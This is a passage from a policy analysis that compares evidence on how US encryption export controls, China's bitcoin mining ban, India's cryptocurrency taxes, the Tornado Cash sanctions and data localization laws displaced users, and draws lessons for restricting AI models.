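The database has weaknesses even as a list of products. For an earlier edition, Trusted Information Systems had brochures for all of the 800-odd products, foreign and American, but had obtained fewer than 10% of the products themselves. The count also tends to grow because people mostly add to the database. Hoffman and colleagues described the 149 additions as new to the market since December 1997, but a product could also have been added because nobody had noticed it before. Mexico's count rose from one to six when they discovered five products from Seguridata Privada, a company that had existed since 1996.

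The internet was also growing quickly, from 5.8 million host computers in January 1995 to 43.2 million four years later. Demand for encryption would have grown in every country under any export policy, and Hoffman and colleagues partly credited the new products to shared internet standards and electronic commerce. They formally concluded only that foreign development was continuing and spreading to new countries, and that communication products were growing fastest. They didn't claim to have measured the effect of the controls.

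*A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products* (Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar, 2016) repeated the 1999 count and described the earlier work as proof that export restrictions "did nothing to reduce" the availability of encryption worldwide. The 1999 count cannot show this because it has no counterfactual. Without the controls, there might have been 1,200 foreign products, or 500 if free competition from American firms had reduced their number.

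American products offer a rough comparison that the 1999 team did not make. The American half of their database barely changed, since they did not set out to update it, but other counts covered both halves:

| Count | Foreign products | American products | Foreign share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software Publishers Association, October 1994 | 394 | 476 | 45% |
| Trusted Information Systems, December 1997 | 656 | 963 | 41% |
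| Hoffman and colleagues, June 1999 | 805 | not updated | unknown |
| Schneier and colleagues, February 2016 | 546 | 319 | 63% |

The foreign share of encryption products fell slightly between 1994 and 1997, while the export controls were in force. It should have risen if the controls were driving the industry abroad. The share was much higher in 2016, long after Washington had relaxed them. Different people made these counts using different methods and definitions, so the percentages deserve little weight, but they are a reason not to read the rise from 656 to 805 foreign products as an effect of American policy.

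Americans for Computer Privacy, a coalition of companies, trade associations and advocacy groups that campaigned against the controls, paid for part of the work. Its witness at the June hearing came from the company that owned RSA, then the leading American supplier of encryption. Two of the five researchers worked for a laboratory owned by Network Associates, an American security company, and the judgment that foreign products were as good as American ones rested on that laboratory's experience. That judgment is much more open to bias than the count of 805 products, which would be hard to fabricate.

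The survey still had political influence. Senator John Kerry read its figures aloud at the hearing and said he had changed his mind about the controls. Three months later, the administration announced its largest relaxation of them. George Washington University's *Survey of World Wide Availability of Cryptographic Products* says the project "arguably" led to changes in the rules. The qualifier is fair, since industry had been pressing for the same changes for years.

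### Rival evidence from the government

The Commerce Department and the NSA had studied the same market in 1995 and published a declassified version of their study in January 1996. *New Directions in Commercial Encryption Policy* (Reinsch, 1996) describes their methods. Staff at 31 American embassies reported on demand and market shares, and NSA codebreakers examined 28 foreign products. The Commerce Department sent a questionnaire to about 200 American firms, and 36 replied.

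They found two different markets. In general-purpose software with built-in encryption, such as word processors and databases, American firms had few serious foreign competitors, and most products qualified for export because their encryption was weak. Customers chose these programs for their main functions, so the controls had not yet cost American firms much. In software whose main purpose was security, American firms faced British, German and Israeli rivals, and local vendors held much of their home markets. Weak encryption defeats the purpose of such software, so many American makers sold only at home. Sources in about half the countries believed the controls had reduced the American share, and some thought they had encouraged local production.

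Displacement happened in the smaller market where encryption was the whole product. Encryption software of all kinds made up only 1–3% of the software market at the time. The same could apply to AI. A firm that uses a chatbot inside an office suite may put up with a restricted version, while a firm that specifically needs the withheld capability has a reason to switch.

The agency that stood to lose most from strong encryption helped write the government study, and its 18% response rate is poor. Some of the study's evidence went against the administration. According to the press release in FAS's *PRD/NSC 48*, customers could not judge real encryption strength and sometimes chose a foreign product with a strong label over an apparently weaker American one, even when the label was false. Users who switched to foreign products could therefore have worse protection than they believed.

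The National Research Council reviewed product literature and found many foreign products with security weaknesses. One British product accepted a single-character key, and an Israeli one came with a vendor's "super-password". But the Council had no reason to think that American security products were better on average. In 1999 the Commerce Department still held that American encryption was generally superior, while Hoffman and colleagues called foreign and American products comparable. Neither judgment is well supported, because nobody had tested a representative sample.

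*Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (National Research Council, 1996) recommended that the government progressively relax export controls without abolishing them. It recommended making products with 56-bit DES easy to export, provided that vendors gave the government full technical details in confidence. Keeping some controls, it argued, would "buy time" for the intelligence agencies to adjust. According to the report, widespread use of encryption was inevitable in the long run because export controls can slow the spread of products but not of knowledge.

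The council's argument for relaxing the controls is close to the claim now made about AI. It warned that if overly strict rules let foreign vendors take the market, Washington would lose its influence over how people abroad used encryption and would find it harder to know what was on sale. It also warned that foreign governments might press their vendors to sell American firms deliberately weak products, a risk also raised in the AI debate. These were forecasts about a market that American firms still dominated, and the committee had no cases in which the loss had already happened.

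### What outlasted the rules

Free software was the most durable substitute. After American distributors removed the encryption from Kerberos, an Australian programmer, Eric Young, wrote replacement code and added it, which gave the rest of the world a full version. He and a colleague then wrote SSLeay, a free library for securing web connections. Other volunteers turned it into OpenSSL in 1998, and a large share of the world's web servers came to depend on it. Evasion of the controls also helped strong encryption spread abroad. In 1999 Hoffman told a reporter that he was holding a magazine from a French newsstand with a disc of strong encryption programs, including the American program Pretty Good Privacy.

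Commercial products lasted less well. Very few of the products from 1999 reappeared in the 2016 survey by Schneier and colleagues, which found 865 products from 55 countries, 546 of them from outside the United States. The total is lower than in 1999, more because the searches differed than because the industry shrank, and *Worldwide Encryption Products Survey* (Schneier, 2016) acknowledges that its database was incomplete and contained errors. Of the foreign products, 44% were free (Help Net Security, *Government-mandated crypto backdoors are pointless, says report*) and 34% were open source, meaning that anyone could inspect and change the code. These products would be the hardest to reach if a government tried to restrict encryption again, since many have no company behind them that depends on sales.

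Many websites went on accepting the export-grade encryption methods of the 1990s long after the rules had changed, because nobody had switched them off. When a browser opens a secure connection to a website, the two computers agree on a method that both support. In 2015 security researchers announced two flaws, FREAK and Logjam, that came from these leftover methods. The flaws involved different ways of agreeing on a key, but both let someone who could tamper with the traffic trick the browser and website into using 512-bit export-grade keys. By then attackers with modest resources could break a 512-bit key and read or alter the connection. Even OpenSSL, which had Australian origins, included the export-grade methods because it had to work with American browsers.

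These flaws belong in any account of the harm the controls did, because they exposed ordinary people, including Americans, some 15 years after the policy had lost its purpose. A count of foreign products would not have included this harm, since it fell on users who had not switched to other products.

### Did the controls delay strong encryption?

Export controls probably delayed ordinary users' adoption of encryption, though nobody knows by how long. The National Research Council judged that the controls had a "nontrivial impact" in slowing the use of encryption worldwide. It reasoned that they clearly reduced foreign sales of American products, that very few foreign vendors offered encryption inside general-purpose software, and that American firms made over half of the world's information technology sales. American vendors' complaints about lost sales support the first point, since a rule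 with no effect could not have reduced their sales.

This reasoning has a serious weakness, because few people used encryption in the United States either, where it was legal at any strength. The council therefore attributed the low use abroad to some mixture of the controls and lack of interest. The American comparison is also imperfect, because the one-version problem had made strong encryption less convenient at home. A better test would compare the share of web connections with strong encryption in the United States and elsewhere before and after January 2000. None of these studies did that, and a product count cannot replace it.

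For determined users, the delay was small or nonexistent. Major powers wrote their own encryption, and Reinsch told the senators that a committed terrorist could find a way around the policy. McNamara answered that the NSA could deal with individual cases. She worried about ubiquitous encryption, in which ordinary products scrambled everything by default. A policy aimed at preventing this could succeed even if every serious adversary had strong encryption, as long as most people didn't use it.

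### Where the comparison with AI fails

A few programmers could write strong encryption from published algorithms, and an ordinary personal computer could run it. Training a leading AI model takes a great deal of money and thousands of specialised chips, which the United States also restricts. Far fewer organisations can therefore create a substitute, so a restriction on AI should stay effective longer than one on encryption, unless one of those organisations releases its model's weights. After a release, the two cases are much more alike, because copying a file costs almost nothing. Running a large model is still harder than running an encryption program, so many users still rely on cloud hosts.

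Foreign AI models may also be weaker substitutes than foreign encryption products were. Once a foreign product used a sound 128-bit algorithm, its buyer had little to gain from an American one. AI models keep improving, so a foreign model that matches the best model from six months ago may not be good enough for current tasks. A restriction on AI can therefore keep some value while foreign developers catch up, provided that the newest capabilities are what matter.

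The comparison with encryption is also misleading in the other direction, because AI models can be hosted. Encryption software in the 1990s ran on the customer's own computer, so neither Netscape nor Brokat could watch what its users encrypted or withdraw the program from someone who abused it. When a customer switched from Netscape to Brokat, Washington lost its ability to break the weak keys and some of its knowledge of the product, but neither vendor had been supervising its users. Someone who leaves a hosted AI model for a downloaded one escapes all of the provider's controls, and the 1990s record can't show how damaging that is.

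Encryption controls and AI restrictions also have different main targets. The NSA wanted to keep ordinary traffic readable and could tolerate some determined users having strong encryption. Many AI restrictions are aimed at the determined users, such as a hostile state or a criminal group seeking help with an attack. The encryption controls seem to have slowed most users but missed the most motivated. AI controls that worked the same way would fail at that aim, though they might still stop the opportunistic amateurs who matter most in Commey's model.

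## Cryptocurrency rules: mining and trading records

Restrictions on cryptocurrencies, digital money that runs on a shared public ledger, produced far better records than the encryption controls of the 1990s, which left counts of products but almost no records of use. Researchers can follow cryptocurrency activity from country to country month by month, but they have more trouble tracking people who hide it.

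Bitcoin, the largest cryptocurrency, has no company or central bank behind it. Computers around the world each keep a copy of its ledger, and "miners" compete to add the next block of transactions by making guesses until one meets a set target. The winner receives new bitcoins. Hashrate is the computing power used for this guessing, usually given in exahashes per second (EH/s), or billions of billions of guesses a second. Most people who own bitcoin have never mined any and instead buy it on an exchange, a company that swaps ordinary money for cryptocurrency and usually holds the coins for its customers. An exchange needs bank accounts and a legal address, so a government can license it, tax its customers' trades or order banks to stop dealing with it. Miners are harder to regulate. They need a lot of electricity and floor space, which inspectors can look for, but a small operation with its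 own power supply can escape notice.

### China's ban on mining

China banned bitcoin mining in late spring 2021, citing financial stability and energy conservation, while most other countries still allowed it. The main record of what followed is a map kept by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance at the University of Cambridge. The map relies on data from mining pools, groups of miners who combine their computing power (hashrate) and share the rewards. A pool can see the internet address each miner connects from. According to the centre's *Methodology*, a few pools with 32–38% of the world's hashrate reported their totals by country, and the researchers scaled these up to the whole network.

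The pre-ban figures below come from *New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus* (Rauchs, 2021). Most of the later figures come from *Geographic shift* (Rauchs, 2021) and *Bitcoin mining* (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 2022). China's June figure appears in *China Can't Seem to Stop Bitcoin Mining* (CoinDesk, 2022).

| Month | China's reported share of hashrate | American share |
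|---|---|---|
| September 2019 | 75.5% | 4.1% |
| April 2021 | 46% | 16.8% |
| June 2021 | 34.3% | 21.8% |
| August 2021 | 0% | 35.4% |
| January 2022 | 21.1% | 37.8% |

China's share stood at zero in July and August 2021 and then jumped to 22.3% in September.

Most of the rise in the American share from 16.8% to 35.4% came from China's reported mining dropping out of the total, not from migration. That raised every other country's share, even for countries that added no machines. The United States already had about 31% of mining outside China in April, and it had 35% in August. Growth after that was more substantial, with American hashrate rising from about 43 EH/s in August to 71 EH/s in January 2022. Some of the machines behind that growth had presumably come from China.

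Worldwide, mining recovered quickly. Bitcoin's total computing power, or hashrate, fell 38% in June 2021 and reached a low of 57 EH/s on 27 June. It was back near its earlier level by late December and set a record of 248 EH/s in February 2022. Bitcoin's design made some recovery almost certain. The network resets the mining difficulty about every two weeks so that a new block appears every ten minutes on average (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, *Cambridge Digital Mining Industry Report*, 2025). The reward for each block stays the same however many miners compete for it. After a 38% loss of computing power and a reset, each remaining machine would therefore earn about 61% more bitcoins than before (1 ÷ 0.62), so anyone with a spare machine and cheap power had a reason to switch it on. AI has no such rule, so if a ban removes some of a model's users, rival providers still have to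 win them.

### The doubtful zero

Almost nobody who studies mining believes that it stopped in China for two months and then restarted at a fifth of the world total. Commercial miners work from warehouses with power contracts, so they could not have found or built so many hidden sites within a month. The Cambridge researchers thought it more likely that many miners had kept going and hidden their locations with proxy servers or virtual private networks (VPNs), which make a connection appear to come from somewhere else. They suggested that by September these miners had grown confident enough to connect through servers inside China again. CoinDesk reached the same conclusion but added that the more visible companies did move at least part of their operations abroad.

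In August 2021 the map showed Ireland with 4.7% of world hashrate and Germany with 4.5%, although Rauchs found little or no evidence of growing mining in either country. Together those shares come to about 11 EH/s. If all of that was hidden Chinese mining, it would account for a little over a third of the 30 EH/s that reappeared in China in September. The rest must have come from machines that really had been off, or from miners who had pretended to be in countries where mining was more plausible.

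The map also makes it hard to isolate the ban's effect. China's share had already fallen by 29.5 percentage points in the 19 months before April 2021, or about 1.6 points a month. Had it kept falling at that rate, it would have been about 32% in January 2022, but the reported figure was 21.1%. By this estimate, the ban accounts for 11 points of the fall after April and the earlier trend for 14. The estimate is rough because it assumes a steady decline and because the sample of pools changed. Foundry, a pool with a large American business, joined the sample in February 2021, which may have exaggerated China's earlier decline. If so, the ban's effect was larger than 11 points.

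Chinese mining recovered a good deal when measured in computing power instead of shares. China's January 2022 share amounts to about 40 EH/s, compared with about 41 EH/s in June 2021. But mines were closing in June, and China's computing power had been considerably higher in April.

### Mining in China since then

The Cambridge map ends in January 2022, and later estimates come mainly from companies that serve the industry. The latest is Philpot's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2026), written for Luxor, which sells mining hardware and runs a mining pool. Philpot estimates that China had 12.2% of world hashrate in June 2026, behind the United States at 36.7% and Russia at 17.2%. China's 115 EH/s is nearly three times its January 2022 level, although the two figures come from different methods. Philpot reports that China's hashrate fell 8% over the past year because of enforcement in Xinjiang,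 a region with cheap electricity.

Five years after the ban, China is still the world's third-largest mining country. Evidence that does not depend on internet addresses also suggests that substantial mining continues there. According to a Reuters report that GulfBase (2025) republished, Canaan, the second-largest maker of mining machines, earned 2.8% of its revenue in China in 2022 and 30.3% in 2024. Miners told Reuters that they use electricity Xinjiang cannot send elsewhere, and a source at one machine maker pointed to local governments that had built too many data centres. An analyst at the data firm CryptoQuant put China's share of world mining capacity at 15–20%.

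A survey of companies gives a very different picture. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance questioned 49 mining firms with 48% of the network's hashrate for its 2025 report, and 75.4% of the activity they reported was in the United States. People who mine illegally in Xinjiang are unlikely to answer such a survey. Surveys of AI use after a ban would have the same problem, since people who evade the ban have the most reason not to respond.

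The ban's effect on control over mining differed between governments. Miners who moved to the United States came within reach of American courts and regulators, and 41% of the firms in the Cambridge survey were publicly listed, which obliges them to publish accounts. Miners who stayed in China spread out into small sites, some of them off the electricity grid, and the Chinese government can see less of them than before. Other miners went to Kazakhstan, whose share more than doubled to 18.1% between April and August 2021. Power cuts and an internet shutdown then interrupted mining there, the government raised taxes and pursued unregistered miners, and by June 2026 the country had dropped out of the top ten.

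Miners' move abroad may have set back one of the ban's aims, saving energy. The Cambridge researchers cite work by the economist Alex de Vries and colleagues suggesting that the ban worsened Bitcoin's environmental footprint. In the rainy season of 2020, as much as 61% of Chinese mining took place in Sichuan, which has abundant hydropower, and miners who moved abroad lost access to it. In terms of the backfire condition, relocated mining may have done more harm per unit than the mining it replaced.

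### India's tax on trades

India taxed cryptocurrency trading instead of banning it. On 1 February 2022 the government announced a 30% tax on gains, which took effect in April and allowed no deduction for losses. From July it also required exchanges to withhold 1% of the value of most sales, even if the seller made no profit. Sellers can credit the 1% against their tax bill for the year, but they can't use the money in the meantime. A trader who sells and rebuys an entire balance 50 times has about 40% of it withheld. Foreign exchanges did not withhold this tax.

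The Esya Centre, a technology think tank in New Delhi, published two studies of the result by its adjunct fellow Vikash Gautam. The first, *Virtual Digital Asset Tax Architecture in India* (Gautam, 2022), estimates that about $3.85 billion of trading moved from Indian to foreign exchanges between February and October 2022. Nobody had records of where individual traders went, so he used visits to exchanges' websites as a stand-in. Before the announcement, foreign exchanges received 49.5% of Indian visits to the six exchanges he studied. He counted foreign visits above that share as displaced and multiplied them by the average trading volume per Indian user, which gave $2.9 billion. The remaining $0.95 billion is trading by people he assumed would have joined Indian exchanges if earlier growth had continued.

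His figures for the exchanges themselves are much firmer. Trading on Indian exchanges fell 97% between January and October 2022, while trading on the large foreign exchanges fell 36% in a weak market. Something specific to India clearly caused much of the drop on its exchanges.

The $3.85 billion is much less secure, for several reasons:

- Visits are a poor guide to trading. Average monthly visits to the Indian exchanges *rose* by 56% between January and October while their trading nearly disappeared. Gautam smoothed the visits over six months, which delays any fall, but smoothing can hardly hide a collapse on that scale.
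- His own estimates conflict. By a separate method, he calculated that the tax changes cost Indian exchanges about $3.2 billion of trading. That is less than the amount he says moved abroad, which would mean that more than 100% of the lost trading reappeared elsewhere.
- Only $849 million of the shift, 22%, came after the 1% tax began in July. Most came earlier, under the announcement and the 30% tax on gains, so people who cite the whole sum as the effect of the transaction tax are overstating it. By July, however, there was little trading left on Indian exchanges to move.

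### The 90% figure

Gautam (2023) estimated in *Impact Assessment of Tax Deducted at Source* that Indians traded about 3.5 trillion rupees ($40 billion) of cryptocurrency on foreign platforms between July 2022 and early October 2023, more than 90% of their total cryptocurrency trading. The estimate is based on peer-to-peer trades, in which the buyer sends rupees to the seller's bank account while a foreign exchange holds the coins until the seller confirms payment. The bank sees an ordinary transfer between two people, and the exchange never handles rupees, so it needs no Indian bank account.

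Gautam collected these peer-to-peer trades by copying the advertisements on three foreign exchanges, Binance, Huobi and KuCoin, every hour from May to October 2023. On Binance alone they came to about 111 billion rupees, 8% more than all trading on the Indian exchanges he studied over the same months. But most of this money was entering or leaving the market, and a trader may buy and sell many times in between. Gautam surveyed executives at seven Indian exchanges partly to find out how much trading each rupee of peer-to-peer volume represents.

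His $40 billion estimate starts from $52 million in daily trading by Indians on Binance. That is about six times the daily peer-to-peer volume he collected, and the difference probably comes from the executives' answers. He multiplied the $52 million by 1.67, because Binance received about 60% of Indian visits to foreign exchanges, and then by the 458 days since the tax began. Without the factor of six, the foreign share would be about 70% instead of more than 90%. Some such factor is reasonable because deposits understate trading, but nobody has measured it, and the executives who probably supplied it run the businesses that wanted the tax cut to 0.01%.

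Neither study names a funder. The first had "knowledge support" from Taxsutra, a tax information service, and the second had help with its survey from the Bharat Web3 Association, a trade body for the Indian industry. Industry involvement does not make the figures wrong, but it matters most where a figure depends on judgment, as it does here.

The 2023 study also compared Indians' use of Indian exchanges with their use of foreign ones to estimate the policy's effect. The foreign exchanges served as the control group, which the policy should not affect, but displaced users moved to them. Suppose 100 people leave an Indian exchange and all of them join a foreign one. Use falls by 100 in one group and rises by 100 in the other, so the estimated effect is 200. The estimated falls of 44–74% over the following year may therefore be much too large. The 2022 study's comparison of trading volumes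 avoided this problem because its control group was the worldwide business of Binance, Coinbase and Kraken, which Indian trading was far too small to affect.

Neither study gives a baseline for peer-to-peer trading, because Gautam had no such data from before the tax began. Foreign exchanges already attracted half of Indian visits in January 2022, so an offshore share of 90% in 2023 doesn't mean that the tax displaced 90% of trading. Still, other signs suggest that many users left. One foreign exchange reported more than 450,000 sign-ups in the month after the 1% tax began, and India rose from 82nd to 5th in the analytics firm Chainalysis's rankings of peer-to-peer trading between 2022 and 2023. Tax receipts confirm that little trading stayed on the taxed route. The government collected 2.6 billion rupees in 15 months, which at 1% implies taxed sales of about 260 billion rupees, or $3 billion.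 Indian exchanges had traded $4.7 billion in January 2022 alone.

### Studies that found little flight

Feinstein and Werbach (2021), in *The Impact of Cryptocurrency Regulation on Trading Markets*, tested whether regulation drives traders to other countries and found almost no evidence that it does. They collected dozens of major regulatory actions from jurisdictions including China, the EU, Japan, South Korea, Britain and the United States. These covered new licensing systems, anti-money-laundering rules, court decisions and enforcement against particular firms. For each one, they checked whether Bitcoin and Ethereum trading on exchanges in that jurisdiction was unusually high or low around the time of the event. They ran hundreds of versions of the statistical model, and hardly any showed traders leaving or arriving.

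They make a strong argument from this finding. Traders can easily move to a foreign exchange, since trading requires no factory and hardly any equipment. If regulation does not drive away even traders, it is less likely to drive away businesses that find moving difficult. AI users are more like traders than factories, so the finding bears directly on predictions that users will flee AI rules.

The null result is good evidence against mass flight but poor evidence against moderate flight. *The Dog that Didn't Bark*, the professors' own summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, reports results for 23 American actions, and in most cases the range of plausible effects extended far above and below zero. Cryptocurrency trading swings so much from day to day that a real departure of, say, a tenth of traders could go undetected.

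Auer and Claessens had reached a different view in 2018, in work for the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks. They studied how the price of bitcoin moved after regulatory news. When the American securities regulator rejected a proposed bitcoin fund in March 2017, the price fell 16% within five minutes. News of outright bans caused large losses that generally grew over the next ten days, and news of anti-money-laundering rules and limits on links with banks also lowered prices. General warnings about the risks had very little effect, and news of a specific legal framework lighter than securities law raised prices.

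Auer and Claessens argued that national rules have force because most people need a bank, an exchange or another regulated firm to turn ordinary money into cryptocurrency. Using a foreign exchange may also require a foreign bank account. The clearest sign of such barriers was the "Kimchi premium": bitcoin regularly cost more in South Korea than in the United States, at times by over 50%, because traders could not buy enough in the United States and sell it in South Korea to close the gap. But Auer and Claessens also saw bitcoin trading shift "massively" towards other Asian currencies when China hinted at strict regulation in early 2017. They concluded that a country acting alone could affect the market, and that rules would need more international coordination as trading across borders became easier.

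*Bitcoin Market Segmentation and Regulatory Effect* (Dufouleur, 2026), a working paper from the French central bank, is the newest of the studies and covers the longest period. It lists rules in 28 countries since 2009 by the date they took effect, and uses prices from 22 countries since September 2013. Dufouleur measured the percentage gap between the local price of bitcoin, converted to dollars, and the American price, whichever is higher. If bitcoin costs $30,000 in the United States and the equivalent of $33,000 or $27,000 elsewhere, the gap is 10%. Her model accounts for permanent differences between countries and for shocks that hit all of them in the same week.

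Countries with more rules had smaller gaps. This effect came from rules that made the market more transparent or reliable, such as applying banking, payment and securities law to cryptocurrency firms, and from "sandboxes", which let firms test products under relaxed rules. Partial bans, mostly on banks dealing in cryptocurrency, widened the gap. These effects appeared only in the long term.

Dufouleur's results do not show whether rules cause integration. A country with a competent financial regulator probably also has good banks and few barriers to moving money, and those alone would keep its bitcoin price close to the American one. Her 22 countries do not include India because its price series starts too late, and she left out tax rules because she could date too few of them. Her findings therefore neither confirm nor contradict Gautam's.

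### Why the results differ

The four bodies of work measured different things:

| Work | Rules studied | What was measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gautam, both studies | Indian taxes on gains and on trades | Trading, web visits, app use, peer-to-peer advertisements | Collapse at home, large but uncertain shift abroad |
| Feinstein and Werbach | Dozens of new rules, enforcement actions and rulings | Unusual trading around each event | Almost no detectable flight |
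| Auer and Claessens | News of bans, legal status and money-laundering rules | World price of bitcoin over one to ten days | Large falls after news of bans |
| Dufouleur | Rules in force, by type | Gap between local and American prices over years | Transparency rules narrow it, partial bans widen it |

The type of rule is probably the most important reason the findings differ. A licensing rule burdens the exchange, and a customer may notice little beyond an identity check. India taxed traders on every sale, and they could avoid the tax by opening an account elsewhere. Most of the events in Feinstein and Werbach's data did not combine a heavy burden on traders with an easy way to avoid it, so an average over all of them would show little movement even if a few rules drove many traders away. An AI rule that requires developers to test their models resembles a licensing rule. An order that cuts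 users off resembles a ban, and India's tax is a closer comparison for it than the average of dozens of licensing and enforcement events.

Traders also respond at different times. Some may wait to see whether an announcement is enforced, since some never are. Others react at once. In India, visits to foreign exchanges pulled ahead in the month of the budget speech, five months before the transaction tax began. Dufouleur's finding that rules matter in the long term but not in the short term could explain why a study of trading around each event found no effect.

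Prices and volumes can suggest opposite conclusions about the same rule. A wide price gap means that people in the country cannot easily trade with the outside world, so a partial ban that widens the gap has contained at least part of the market. A fall in local trading volume may mean that people moved their trading abroad or that they stopped. Dufouleur's review mentions a study by Borri and Shakhnov that found a substantial fall in Chinese trading after the 2017 rules, and effects on volumes and prices in other countries. To measure the leakage rate, researchers would need the same users' trading volumes at home and abroad, which none of these studies had.

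In judging whether a restriction weakens control, where users move matters as much as the rate at which they move. An Indian who opened an account on Binance moved from an exchange that reported to the Indian tax authorities to one that did not. Binance can still see its customers' trades and close their accounts, much as a foreign AI company can monitor and cut off users of a hosted model. Gautam accordingly recommended that India authorise an agency to block foreign platforms that do not comply, and use registration with its financial intelligence unit to identify compliant exchanges. Direct trades between two people without an exchange leave much less to regulate, but Gautam's peer-to-peer data cover only trades that passed through an exchange.

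### Tornado Cash, a service without an operator

The closest cryptocurrency equivalent to an open-weight model is Tornado Cash, a "mixer" that hides where money came from. Users deposit coins into a common pool and withdraw the same amount to a new address, which breaks the visible link between the deposit and the withdrawal. The service runs on "smart contracts", programs stored on the Ethereum network's ledger. In 2020 its developers gave up the power to change or stop the main contracts, so they could not shut down the service, just as a developer cannot recall downloaded weights.

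In August 2022 the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, making it illegal for Americans to use, and said that North Korean hackers had laundered more than $455 million through it. The contracts kept running, but many firms that dealt with the service complied. The website went offline, the code-sharing service GitHub removed the project, and Circle, which issues a digital dollar, froze its coins at the listed addresses. Deposits fell steeply but continued. In November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that the Treasury had exceeded its powers, because the unchangeable contracts had no owner and so were not property it could block. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

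Even a service that nobody could shut down therefore lost much of its use when the companies that made it convenient withdrew. Cloud companies that run open-weight models for customers play a similar role, and a government could put pressure on them in the same way. The fall in deposits is weaker evidence that the sanctions deterred the people they targeted. A law-abiding American who wanted privacy had good reason to stop, but a North Korean hacker was already breaking the law and could call the contracts directly without the website. Total deposits include both groups. A smaller pool with fewer honest users also hides criminals less well, so the sanctions may have hindered the hackers even where they did not deter them.

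## Data localization laws: legal inventories, company surveys and security analyses

Traders who disliked India's tax could open an account with a foreign exchange. Data localization laws bind whoever holds the data, so they leave ordinary users less to decide. A foreign company covered by such a law can put servers in the country, pay a local company to hold the data, or leave. Its users lose something only if it leaves or offers a poorer service.

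### What the laws require

For the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, Del Giovane, Ferencz and Lopez-Gonzalez (2023), in *The nature, evolution and potential implications of data localisation measures*, sorted the laws mainly by whether the data may also go abroad:

| What the law requires | May the data also go abroad? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A copy at home | Yes | British company accounts |
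| Storage at home, with exceptions | Only in cases the law lists | Electronic health records in Australia |
| Storage only at home | No | Payment data in India |
| Storage and processing only at home | No | Public-sector data held by cloud companies in Saudi Arabia |

A few governments have decided that they only need access to data, wherever it is stored. From 2006 Denmark required firms to keep their accounts in the country, with some exceptions. Since 2015 firms have been able to keep them anywhere, provided the authorities can easily get them. Other governments have become stricter. *The National Security Internet* (Chander, 2026) describes a demand for what it calls "data localization squared", under which the local servers must be run by a local company over which foreign governments have no legal power.

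OECD/WTO's *Economic Implications of Data Regulation* (2025) lists five main reasons governments give for data rules: protecting citizens' privacy, letting regulators and tax inspectors see records, guarding national security, keeping computer systems secure and building up domestic industry. Del Giovane and colleagues caution that the stated reason is not always the real one, since a government can cite cybersecurity when it mainly wants to help local firms.

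In the newest official count, the OECD (2026) found that 46 of the 129 countries it tracks required firms to store certain data locally in 2025, nearly twice as many as a decade earlier. Del Giovane and colleagues counted individual rules rather than countries and found 96 in force in 40 countries by early 2023. More than two-thirds of these rules banned transfers abroad. The share was 91% in countries outside the OECD and 35% in member countries.

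Both counts give a rule on gambling records the same weight as a rule on all personal data. The count of rules also leaves out laws that limit transfers without explicitly requiring local storage. The best-known example, the EU's data protection law, has contributed to delays in AI products.

### Russia's law and LinkedIn

In 2014 Russia passed a law that required internet companies to keep Russian citizens' personal data on servers in Russia. The law firm Debevoise (2017) told clients that companies could send the data abroad after first entering and updating it in a Russian database. The law was therefore close to the mildest kind of localization, which requires only a local copy.

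LinkedIn, the American professional network, stored its data outside Russia, where it reportedly had more than 6 million users (Richter, 2017, *Court bans access to LinkedIn*). Roskomnadzor, the Russian communications regulator, took the company to court and won in August 2016. The Moscow City Court upheld the ruling on 10 November, and a week later Roskomnadzor ordered telecoms companies to block the site. LinkedIn met the regulator in Moscow that December, but the talks had failed by March 2017. Fortune (2017) reported that the company believed it complied with all applicable laws, while Roskomnadzor said LinkedIn had refused to move its data storage to Russia.

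Other companies accepted the law. According to IBTimes UK's *Russia to block access to LinkedIn following court ruling on user data*, Roskomnadzor said that Google, Uber, eBay and Booking.com had already taken steps to move data to Russia. Microsoft, which was buying LinkedIn at the time, passed an inspection under the same law in 2016, according to Elterman's *Why LinkedIn was banned in Russia*. LinkedIn had itself agreed to censor politically sensitive content to operate in China, so a general refusal to follow local rules cannot explain its decision in Russia.

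Nobody seems to have counted where LinkedIn's Russian users went. Some kept using the site through VPNs, and in January 2017 the authorities told Apple and Google to remove the LinkedIn app from their stores. The Moscow Times (2016) reported that a Russian rival expected an influx of users. The earliest comparable audience data come from *Online Social Media Consumption in a Turbulent Society* (Davydov, 2026), which used panels of tens of thousands of Russian internet users to track 20 networks from 2022 to September 2024. LinkedIn and TenChat, a Russian business network that opened in 2021, were both among the ten smallest. So no Russian copy of LinkedIn had grown large, but the data begin more than five years after the block and cannot show what the 6 million users did at the time. They may have moved to general social networks or job sites, or stopped using such sites.

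The Russian state gained no control over LinkedIn's data, which stayed on the company's own servers, but it did gain control over the data of companies that complied. A Russian court can order a search of a database in Moscow much more easily than one in California. The block cannot have caused the moves that Roskomnadzor had already announced, although the lawsuit may have hurried them. An enforcement case is therefore weak evidence of who controls the data under a localization law, since courts mostly hear cases against companies that refused to comply.

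### What companies say they would do

In May and June 2022, the OECD and the World Trade Organization (WTO) surveyed 85 firms in 32 countries through an online questionnaire. On average, the firms expected a requirement to store data locally to raise their data management costs by 16%, or by 55% if the law also banned transfers abroad. Eight percent said such a ban would end their international operations.

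Much of that 55% comes from an assumption by Del Giovane and colleagues, who assigned a 500% cost increase to each firm that would stop operating. These firms, 8% of the sample, contribute 40 of the 55 points (0.08 × 500). The other 92% contribute the remaining 15, an average increase of about 16%. Most of the difference between the mild and strict rules therefore comes from the few firms that would leave, and the typical firm did not expect costs to differ greatly between the two. The respondents also chose to take part, and they were predicting their behaviour instead of reporting it.

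Del Giovane and colleagues also interviewed 11 companies in electronic payments, cloud computing and air travel, most headquartered in G7 countries. Payment companies said they pay for local servers in large markets, and may then offer fewer services or raise prices. They said they may leave small markets or stop investing in them. Cloud companies said that under the strictest rules they would operate only where they already had data centres or where a new one would pay for itself.

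Market size explains this pattern. If a local data centre costs $20 million a year and a provider keeps 25 cents of each dollar of sales before paying for the centre, it needs $80 million of annual sales in that country to break even. A provider can easily reach that in a large economy, but in a small one the same law amounts to an access ban. Governments can reduce this risk by exempting small services. Türkiye's 2020 rule for social networks, for instance, covers only those with more than a million daily users in the country.

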